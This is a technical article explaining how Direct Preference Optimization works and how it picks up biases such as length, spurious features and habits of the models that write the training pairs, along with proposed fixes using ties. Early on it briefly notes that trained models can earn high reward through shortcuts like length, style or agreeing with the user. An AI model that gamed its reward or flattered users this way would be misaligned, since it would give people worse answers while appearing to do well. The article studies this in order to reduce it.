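# How Direct Preference Optimization Acquires Bias: Length, Spurious Features, the Reference Model and Likelihood Displacement

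## How DPO trains a model from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each *preference pair* in its training data consists of a prompt and two responses, one that a person or another model has marked as better (the chosen response) and one marked as worse (the rejected response). Rafailov and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that made ChatGPT possible. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026), Lambert writes that developers of leading models still use DPO and related methods extensively, largely because they are easy to run.

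DPO-trained models often learn unintended behaviors. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang, et al., 2024) lists response length and style among the shortcuts by which a DPO-trained model can achieve a high reward without giving better answers. Some of these behaviors come from the data and some from the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), and distinguishing between them requires examining the loss fairly closely.

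### The reward model that DPO removes

RLHF starts from a model trained to imitate example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer samples pairs of answers from this model and asks people which answer in each pair they prefer. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number, $r(x,y)$.

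Getting from comparisons to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it puts the probability of that choice at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

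where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts: adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt would change none of the predictions. Training the reward model means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs.

In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model itself, now under the name of the *policy*, $\pi_\theta$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The aim is high reward, but the reward model is only a rough proxy for what people want, and a policy that maximizes it without restraint ends up with text that scores well and reads badly. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model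 from which the policy started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy, so it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. By Xiao and colleagues' count, classic RLHF needs four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two.

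### From the penalized objective to a loss on pairs

DPO rests on the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, a little rearrangement turns the objective into

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. It does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$. The probability of each response under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

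Unfortunately nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can supply. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ gives every response an *implicit reward*:

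$$\hat{r}(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the *margin*, and the DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the margin in the place of the reward difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\text{margin})\big], \qquad \text{margin} = \hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l).$$ There is no separate reward model any more and no reinforcement learning, just a classification loss over a fixed set of pairs $\mathcal{D}$.

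The derivation is exact, but it assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a real network has limited parameters, so it can express only some of the possible implicit rewards. If the reward behind the labels is not among them, the argument that DPO and RLHF share an optimum no longer holds. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) adds that lowering the DPO loss is not theoretically guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

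### One pair worked through

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Every term is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have very negative totals. For example, a response of 40 tokens averaging −1.2 each has a log-probability of −48. DPO uses these totals without dividing by the number of tokens.

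Suppose that β is 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and that training changes the log-probabilities of one pair as follows.

| Response | Reference model | Policy after training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −48 | −46 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −60 | −66 | −6 | −0.6 |

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or 0.693. After training, the margin is $0.2 - (-0.6) = 0.8$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8)$, or 0.371. Under Bradley–Terry, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out, $\sigma$ of the margin is the predicted probability that an annotator picks the chosen response. After training, that probability is 69% in this example.

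That is modest confidence for a large change in the model. The chosen response is now about 7 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about 1/400 as likely. With β at 0.1, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by 10 to add 1 to the margin.

How hard a pair pulls on the policy depends on its current margin. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

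A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, both with the weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. In the example the weight has dropped to 0.31, and at a margin of 4 it would be below 0.02. A pair that the policy orders wrongly, with a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88. This weighting is sensible if the labels are right, because it concentrates training on the pairs the policy gets wrong. But a mislabeled pair also keeps a weight above 0.5 for as long as its margin stays negative.

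### What the loss leaves open

The same pair could also have a different outcome. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls from −48 to −53 and that of the rejected one from −60 to −73, the changes are −5 and −13. The margin is again 0.8, so the loss and the gradient weight are the same as before, but the policy is now about 150 times less likely to produce the preferred answer.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, named this property likelihood underdetermination, meaning that adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. *C2-DPO* (2025) notes that the loss places only one constraint on the two probabilities, so both can rise or both can fall. The loss also doesn't determine which other responses gain the probability that the pair loses, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observes. This underdetermination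 doesn't prove that chosen responses will become less likely in practice, because the gradient includes an upward push on their probability. Their probability often falls anyway, an effect known as likelihood displacement, which needs a separate explanation.

The margin also depends on where the policy started. Regrouping its four log-probabilities gives

$$\text{margin} = \beta\Big[\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

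In the table, the policy's gap between the two responses is 20, but the reference model already had a gap of 12 (its *reference margin*), so only the additional 8 counts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this subtraction, a preference loss could reward responses that were already likely. But the subtraction also means that if the reference model had favoured the rejected response by 30, a policy that still favoured it by 22 would have the same margin of 0.8 and the same low loss.

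The RLHF objective is an average over responses that the policy writes, whereas the DPO loss is an average over pairs in a dataset. In its standard form DPO is *offline*, which *RLHF Workflow* (2024) defines as learning from preferences collected before training, with no further queries to the source of the judgments. *On-policy* data consists of responses sampled from the current policy, but the responses in an offline dataset may come from other models. Lambert gives the example of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, whose developers took the chosen responses from one Qwen 3 model and the rejected responses from a smaller one. If the policy picks up a bad habit that appears in no response in the dataset, offline training never samples the answers that would reveal it.

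Experiments suggest that the source of the responses matters a good deal. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss fixed and changed only where the responses came from. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO with a squared loss, on T5-type models that are now old. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the policies trained on their own fresh samples generally won more comparisons than the offline policies. The offline policies were better at telling which response in a pair was preferred but worse at writing good responses, which suggests that a falling DPO loss is not a reliable sign of a better model.

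Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and online training with the DPO loss on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with a baseline's, the length-controlled win rate rose from 27.3% before training to 53.2% with offline DPO and 83.1% with online DPO. On Math500 problems, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% offline, and to 58.9% when the model generating the answers was updated every 100 steps. The starting model wrote the training answers for the offline runs, so the gap can't be explained by training on another model's text. However, those answers became outdated as the policy changed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outdated answers, because the online runs also received new judgments throughout, from a reward model or an answer checker. The size of the gap also varies between comparisons. Lambert, looking at studies comparing DPO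 with full reinforcement learning, describes DPO as only "a hair behind".

### What counts as bias

Bias here means a systematic tendency in the trained policy's answers towards a property that the dataset's builders did not want to teach, such as length, a turn of phrase, a layout or agreement with the user. This meaning is broader than social prejudice and differs from the statistical one, which describes an estimator that is off on average.

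Such a bias can be in the labels before training begins. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers slightly too often, length becomes a spurious feature, one that predicts the label without being a reason to prefer the answer, and any method that fits the labels well will reproduce it. Training can also strengthen a slight bias in the data or create a new one. Comparing the policy's answers with the data helps to distinguish these cases. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for a set of conversations with an AI assistant in which chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long on average. The labels do favor longer answers, but the difference of about four tokens is much smaller than the increase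 after training.

Some strengthening, however, comes from the objective that DPO shares with RLHF. Suppose annotators choose answers with a certain feature 55% of the time when everything else is equal. Bradley–Terry then gives a reward difference of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. The optimal policy multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so with β at 0.1 the odds of the feature rise by a factor of $e^2$, roughly 7.4. If half of the reference model's answers had the feature, 88% of the optimal policy's answers will have it. A perfectly trained RLHF policy with the same reward and the same β would also reach 88%, so finding more of a property in the policy than in the data is not enough to show that the DPO loss is the cause.

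## Why DPO learns features that only correlate with preference

Annotators who overrate length pass that bias on to the model. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) argues that even when annotators judge only quality, DPO will almost always put some weight on a feature such as length if it correlates with quality in the training pairs, and that adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't fix this. Much of the argument holds up, but it has an exception that applies to more cases than the wording of the theorem suggests.

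### DPO as logistic regression

Suppose that a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, its features, describes each response. Moya and colleagues split the list into causal features $\phi_c$, which determine how good the response is, and spurious features $\phi_s$, which do not. They assume that changing the spurious features while holding the causal ones fixed would leave human preferences unchanged. They also assume a *log-linear* policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features:

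$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}.$$

The vector $\Delta\phi$ is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and $\tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the change in the weights since the reference model. The normalizing constants cancel within a pair, so the margin is $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi$ and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$. Minimizing this loss is logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, here the feature differences $\Delta\phi$.

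At the start of training, $\tilde\theta$ is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half in the gradient. The average gradient is therefore $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$ is the average feature difference. If chosen responses contain more of a spurious feature on average, the first step raises the weight on that feature. This happens whatever the reason for the surplus, such as the annotators' taste or a habit of the model that wrote most of the chosen responses.

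The first step doesn't settle where training ends up, though. For small margins, $\sigma(-z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$, which makes the gradient linear in the weights:

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the average squared difference in each feature, and the other entries (the cross-moments) hold the average product of the differences in two features. Training comes to rest where the gradient vanishes, at

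$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

With one causal feature, one spurious feature, average squared differences of 1 and a cross-moment of $\rho$, the solution for the spurious weight is

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\left[\frac{\mu_s}{1-\rho^2} - \frac{\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}\right].$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term *mean spurious bias* and the second *correlation leakage*. Their general formula has the same two terms, with matrices in place of $\rho$. They describe leakage as weight that should go to the causal features but ends up on the spurious ones. That description is a bit misleading when $\rho$ and $\mu_c$ are both positive, because the term is then negative. If a spurious feature correlates positively with quality, better responses will have more of it, and the second term subtracts the amount that quality explains.

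In this example, β = 1, $\rho = 0.5$ and the average causal difference is 0.05, while the average spurious difference varies.

| Average spurious difference | Mean-bias term | Leakage term | Spurious weight | Causal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.067 | −0.067 | 0.133 |
| 0.025 | +0.067 | −0.067 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | +0.133 | −0.067 | +0.067 | 0.067 |

In the bottom row, the policy gives the spurious feature the same weight as the causal one. In the top row, it learns a negative weight for the spurious feature, even though chosen and rejected responses have the same amount of it on average. These weights are small. A weight of +0.067 multiplies the odds of a response by about 1.07 for each extra unit of the feature. But the solution scales with $1/\beta$, so at β = 0.1 the same data give a weight of 0.67, and each extra unit nearly doubles the odds.

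### When the two terms cancel

The main theorem in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* is that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if the average spurious difference is nonzero or if spurious and causal differences correlate. A footnote defines "generically" to mean that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ drawn at random from a continuous range would have no chance of being one. The paper acknowledges in its proof that the two terms can cancel exactly, as they do in the middle row of the table. That looks like a coincidence, since it requires an average spurious difference of exactly 0.025.

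But nobody draws $\mu$ at random. The annotators' choices produce it from the features of the responses, and under a natural assumption about those choices the cancellation is automatic. Let $d$ be the feature difference between two responses in a fixed order, before anyone has judged them. Suppose annotators follow Bradley–Terry with true weights $\theta^\dagger$, so that they pick the first response with probability $\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top} d)$. Then $\Delta\phi$ equals $d$ if they pick the first response and $-d$ if they pick the second. Its average for that pair is

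$$\big(2\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top} d) - 1\big)\, d \;\approx\; \tfrac12\, d\,d^\top \theta^\dagger,$$

again for small reward differences. Averaging over pairs gives $\mu \approx \tfrac12 \Sigma\,\theta^\dagger$, and putting this into the equilibrium equation gives $\tilde\theta^\star \approx \theta^\dagger/\beta$. If annotators respond to causal features alone, the spurious part of $\theta^\dagger$ is zero, and so is the spurious weight that DPO learns, however strongly the two kinds of feature correlate. In the example, true weights of 0.1 and 0 produce average differences of 0.05 and 0.025, which is the middle row.

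This result doesn't come from the small-margin approximation. Given enough data, logistic regression recovers the true weights whenever the labels follow a logistic model in its input features, so the exact DPO loss has the same minimum. If the feature differences are jointly Gaussian, the linearized terms also cancel for other kinds of label, including error-free ones, as long as the choice depends only on the causal score.

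This matters because the exception is the case Moya and colleagues set up. They infer from their invariance assumption that the true spurious weights are zero, and they define the training objective over preferences generated from those true weights. They correctly remark that the theory needs only the statistics of feature differences, not Bradley–Terry annotators. This doesn't answer the objection, because Bradley–Terry annotators who respond only to causal features produce exactly the statistics that make the terms cancel.

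Their simulations include a test of this case, with 30 runs on 10,000 pairs, β at 0.5, and simulated annotators who responded only to causal features. The total size of the spurious weights rose, drifted back down, and finished above the predicted value. Moya and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation. But the linearized equations also produce a rise and fall. With the middle-row data, the first step moves the causal and spurious weights in a ratio of two to one. The spurious weight climbs to about 0.019, when the causal weight is 0.06, and then sinks back to zero. Sampling noise also keeps the measured size of the spurious weights above zero in any finite dataset. So these runs are weak evidence that the optimum contains a spurious weight. In a companion setting, the simulated annotators also responded to the spurious features,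 which the invariance assumption rules out.

Several departures from the ideal case break the cancellation. Most obviously, annotators may reward the feature itself, in which case it belongs to $\theta^\dagger$ and DPO reproduces it. Because the spurious weight rises and then falls during training, stopping near the peak leaves weight that further training would have removed. Any cap on the size of the weights can have a similar effect. Labels that depend on quality in a way that isn't logistic can also leave some spurious weight when the features aren't Gaussian.

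The departure that probably matters most in practice is that a model's causal features capture quality only imperfectly. Suppose annotators respond to true quality, but the policy has only two equally noisy indicators of it, one of which is spurious. Each indicator carries information about quality that the other lacks, so the best predictor of the labels weights them equally. The bottom row of the table shows this case, with a weight of 0.067 on each. The annotators don't care about the spurious feature, but it helps predict their choices. Since no language model represents the quality of an answer exactly, the practical conclusion of Moya and colleagues still holds, but it depends on this imperfection (or one of the others), not on correlation alone.

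### Why more pairs don't remove the error

A spurious weight does harm only when the policy is applied to responses for which the correlation behind it has weakened or reversed. With the bottom-row weights, the average margin on pairs like the training pairs is $0.067 \times 0.05 + 0.067 \times 0.05$, or about 0.0067. If the spurious feature becomes unrelated to quality, the second product becomes zero and the average margin halves. If the correlation reverses, the two products cancel, and on average the policy no longer favors the better response.

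A larger dataset from the same source would estimate both weights more precisely, but the weight of 0.067 would remain. Moya and colleagues formalize this by splitting the policy's shortfall after deployment into two terms. The estimation term comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs. The shift term is the gap between the best policy for the training distribution and the best policy for the new one. It doesn't depend on the number of pairs, but pairs from a different source, in which the feature is no longer correlated with quality, could reduce it.

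In the linear experiment, as expected, accuracy on familiar pairs rose slightly as the training set grew from 200 pairs to 50,000, while accuracy on pairs with the spurious features reversed stayed just below chance. But the experiment's settings specify labels drawn from causal features alone, and an unrestricted logistic regression trained on such labels would converge to zero weight on the spurious features. The training procedure limited the overall size of the weights, which can push some weight onto correlated features. So the plateau on reversed pairs may not come from the preference data alone.

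The same paper reports a neural network experiment that is closer to practice. A random nonlinear function mixed the causal and spurious features before the network received them, so the network could not access either separately. After DPO training, its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they opposed it. When the correlation was reversed, the network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly, and this did not improve as the dataset grew.

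The linear approximation is within 0.02 of the logistic function for margins up to 1, and within 0.12 for margins up to 2. At larger margins each pair has less effect on training, and the true spurious weights are larger than the formula predicts. Moya and colleagues correct for this in their linear models with a single factor that accounts for the flattening of the loss, and the corrected predictions fit. The analysis also assumes that the features are fixed, and no such correction covers that assumption. A real network changes its features as it trains, and it may pick up an easy shortcut long before it learns to recognize quality. The analysis also covers only how the policy ranks pairs, not what it writes.

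### Training on ties

If the trouble lies in the data, more varied data might fix it. Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in their spurious features. A coin flip decides which response in each tie counts as chosen. The ties then go into the dataset as ordinary preference pairs, and the DPO loss stays as it is. (Length penalties, by contrast, change the loss and deal with only one feature.)

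A model can learn from random labels because the DPO loss rises more for a confident error than it falls for a confident success. Suppose the policy favors the longer of two equally good answers by a margin of 2. The loss is 0.13 if the longer answer is labeled as preferred and 2.13 if the shorter one is. Both labels are equally likely, so the average loss is 1.13, whereas a margin of zero gives a loss of 0.69 under either label. Training therefore pushes the margin on every tie towards zero. The two answers in a tie have the same causal features, so training can only do this by changing the spurious weights.

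In the linearized equation, ties add nothing to the average difference $\mu$, because the coin flips balance out, but they do add to the spurious part of $\Sigma$. If ordinary pairs make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training set, the new equilibrium is

$$\big[\alpha\,\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma^{\text{tie}}\big]\,\tilde\theta^\star_{\text{mix}} = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

If ties make up a quarter of the training set in the bottom row of the table, and their squared spurious difference averages 5, the spurious weight falls from 0.067 to 0.021. The causal weight rises from 0.067 to 0.090 because the causal feature now accounts for more of the preference that the two features had jointly accounted for. In the middle row, where the spurious weight was already zero, ties leave both weights unchanged. The general proof also requires that adding ties does not strengthen the force driving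 the spurious weights, a condition that a badly chosen set of ties could violate when there are several spurious features.

In the neural network experiment, training on a dataset with 25% ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to about 70%. The accuracy gap between agreeing and opposing pairs fell from roughly 70 points to 45, so the model still relied substantially on the spurious correlation. Ties helped only when the dataset was fairly large, because estimation error dominates when there are few pairs.

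Moya and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model on invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's quality, while details such as the building's age, lobby size and number of employees correlated with quality in training but didn't affect it. They tested the model with the correlation intact, absent and reversed.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Correlation absent | Correlation reversed |
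|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The improvement is large, and performance on familiar data does not drop. However, the model trained with ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it absent. This is somewhat suspicious, because a model that simply ignored the irrelevant details should do about equally well in both conditions. The ties may have pushed the model slightly too far, so that it treats a large lobby as a bad sign. That would raise its score in the reversed condition without improving its judgments.

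The harder practical problem is finding the ties, the pairs of equally good responses. A developer can edit a known spurious feature directly, for instance by padding an answer, or vary suspected ones such as tone, layout and length. But someone still has to judge whether the two responses are equally good, and a biased judge will pass that bias on to the policy. If a judge overrates length, they may call a short answer and a slightly worse long one equal. Random labels on that pair will push the policy towards a margin of zero, which it can reach only by overrating length as well.

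### Choosing ties by influence or by margin

Not every tie is worth training on. If the policy already gives both responses the same implicit reward, the tie exerts no pull. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, look for the ties in a given pool that reduce spurious reliance the most. They measure reliance by the *spurious energy* $E$, the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the margin, before scaling by β. The *influence* of a tie is the rate at which $E$ falls as that tie gains a little weight in training:

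$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle.$$

Here $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, $m_j$ is the policy's margin on the tie, and $d_j$ is the spurious difference between the tie's two responses. The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the DPO loss resists changes in the spurious weights once the causal weights have readjusted. The tanh factor is the strength of the tie's push on the spurious weights, and the factor in angle brackets depends on the direction of that push. With several spurious features, the bracketed factor can have the wrong sign, in which case training on the tie increases the policy's reliance on spurious features.

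Influence takes a lot of compute to calculate for a language model, since it needs a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. Ranking ties by the absolute size of their margin takes less, since it needs only the log-probabilities from the policy and the reference model. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that, to first order, this ranking gives the largest expected reduction of any rule that uses only margins, if the spurious differences follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary pairs.

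The theory is accurate in log-linear models. The predicted influence of adding a single tie came within 4.2% of the change observed after retraining, and had the right sign 99.8% of the time. Under reversed correlations, 100 ties selected by margin gave the same accuracy as about 300 random ones. In a neural network with 5,000 ordinary pairs, 500 ties selected from a pool of 2,000 beat 500 random ones by about 7.5 percentage points, and also beat 1,500 random ones.

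These synthetic datasets avoid the cancellation described earlier. The simulated annotators respond only to a hidden quality score. The policy receives noisy causal and spurious indicators of that score, with equal signal strength, so it has to use both to predict the labels well.

For language models, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks. The hotel task had seven irrelevant fields that tracked quality in 85% of cases. A hotel's quality also included a random amount that its description left out, so here too the irrelevant fields carried information that price, distance and stars did not. The other task used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. The safe answer was always the preferred one, and the researchers inserted small blue diamonds so that the safe one usually had more. Deleting the diamonds from the safe answer produced a tie.

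A model that has learned the opposite shortcut will do well on a test where the correlation is reversed, so accuracy on that test can mislead, as *Selective Tie Learning* warns. The table therefore gives accuracy when the spurious features carry no information about quality. It also gives the mean squared margin on held-out ties, which would be zero for a model that ignored the spurious features. The figures are averages over three runs.

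| Ties added to 5,000 pairs | Hotels: accuracy | Hotels: squared margin on ties | Diamonds: accuracy | Diamonds: squared margin on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 27.38 | 71.1% | 20.69 |
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 5.12 | 77.5% | 5.15 |
| 500 by influence | 93.1% | 1.25 | 79.5% | 3.36 |
| 500 by margin | 92.9% | 1.38 | 81.3% | 2.05 |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 0.48 | 84.0% | 0.70 |

The mean squared margin of 27 in the first row is far outside the small-margin theory. It corresponds to a typical margin of about 5 between two equally good hotels, which under the Bradley–Terry formula is over 99% confidence in one of them. Adding ties still lowers the margin. Choosing the ties carefully helps, and the rule that needs less computation does about as well as the one that needs more. The differences are larger when the correlation is reversed. On hotels, 500 ties chosen by margin gave 92.1%,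 compared with 74.6% for random ties and 30.5% for no ties. On diamonds, choosing by margin gave 68.4% and choosing at random gave 59.3%.

Adding all the ties lowered accuracy on diamonds with the correlation intact from 96.1% to 92.6%. Starting each model's training afresh also mattered a great deal. When the researchers continued from the model that had already learned the shortcut, accuracy rose, but so did the squared margin on ties, from 27.38 to 32.75 on hotels with the full pool. A developer who discovers a shortcut after DPO therefore can't count on removing it with a second round of training on ties.

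A run with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a larger and newer model, suggests that size alone doesn't prevent the problem. Without ties, it ranked only 12.7% of hotel pairs correctly under the reversed correlation, lower than the Llama model. With 500 random ties it reached 27.2%, with margin selection 62.6%, and with influence selection 66.2%. These figures are only rough, because this was a single run and margin selection did worse with 400 ties than with 300.

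All these tests depend on researchers planting the shortcut and knowing how to edit it out. When the shortcut is unknown, the first paper suggests pairing responses written for other prompts, which would vary many features at once. *Selective Tie Learning* cautions that such responses generally differ in their causal features too, so the theory doesn't cover them. Neither paper tests whether ties work on natural preference data, where nobody knows the full list of spurious features.

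### How much of this is specific to DPO

Very little of this mechanism is specific to DPO. The reward model in RLHF minimizes the same logistic loss on the same feature differences, with β set to 1 and no reference model, so Moya and colleagues extend their results to it. The reinforcement learning step then passes the bias on to the policy, as in the earlier example of annotators who favored a feature 55% of the time. In practice the two methods can still produce different results, because the correlations in an RLHF policy's own answers may differ from those in the dataset.

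Methods that don't compare responses also learn shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh et al., 2025) compared SFT, DPO and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. The study used synthetic tasks in mathematical reasoning, instruction-following and question answering from documents, with the level of spurious correlation in the training data set at either 10% or 90%. Performance often, but not always, fell at the higher level. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while SFT did better on complex tasks that depended on a long context. SFT's lack of a consistent advantage suggests that the preference loss is not the main cause of shortcut learning.

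## How the models that write the pairs pass on their habits

In many preference datasets, language models write both responses in each pair. A developer collects answers to each prompt from a pool of models and has another model, the judge, rank them. The chosen responses tend to come from stronger models and the rejected ones from weaker models, so they differ in authorship as well as quality.

*Delta learning*, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds preference pairs without a judge. A larger model writes every chosen response, a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, and the difference in size takes the place of a judgment of quality. The larger model doesn't have to be better than the model in training, as long as its answers are clearly better than the smaller model's. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs in this way.

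The method is cheap, but the label records only which model wrote the response. Any habit that distinguishes the two models therefore predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

### A fixed pair of writers

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how much a habit gives away. They imagine a classifier that sees only whether each response has a certain feature. It picks the response with the feature, and guesses when both or neither have it. If the two writers use the feature in fractions $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their answers, the classifier finds the chosen response with accuracy

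$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses bullet lists in 80% of its answers, and the model that writes the rejected responses does so in 30%. If the two models write independently, the pairs divide as follows.

| | Rejected has bullets | Rejected has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen has bullets** | 24% | 56% |
| **Chosen has none** | 6% | 14% |

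The classifier is right on the 56%, wrong on the 6%, and right on half of the remaining 38%, which makes 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same writers leaves this figure where it is. (The proof assumes independence, but the result doesn't need it. However often the two writers use bullets on the same prompt, the top-right share minus the bottom-left share is always 50 points.)

When only one response in a pair has bullets, it is chosen 56 times for every 6 times it is rejected, or odds of 9.3 to 1. By the same calculation as for annotators with a 55% preference, DPO would fit these odds with a reward difference of $\log 9.3$, about 2.2. If the bullets were the only difference between the writers, training would raise the odds of using them by a factor of $e^{2.2/\beta}$. With β at 1 and a reference model that uses bullets in half its answers, the policy would use them in 90%, more often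 than either writer. With β at 0.1, it would use them almost always. The cancellation that can protect DPO from spurious features doesn't help here, because it requires labels that depend only on quality.

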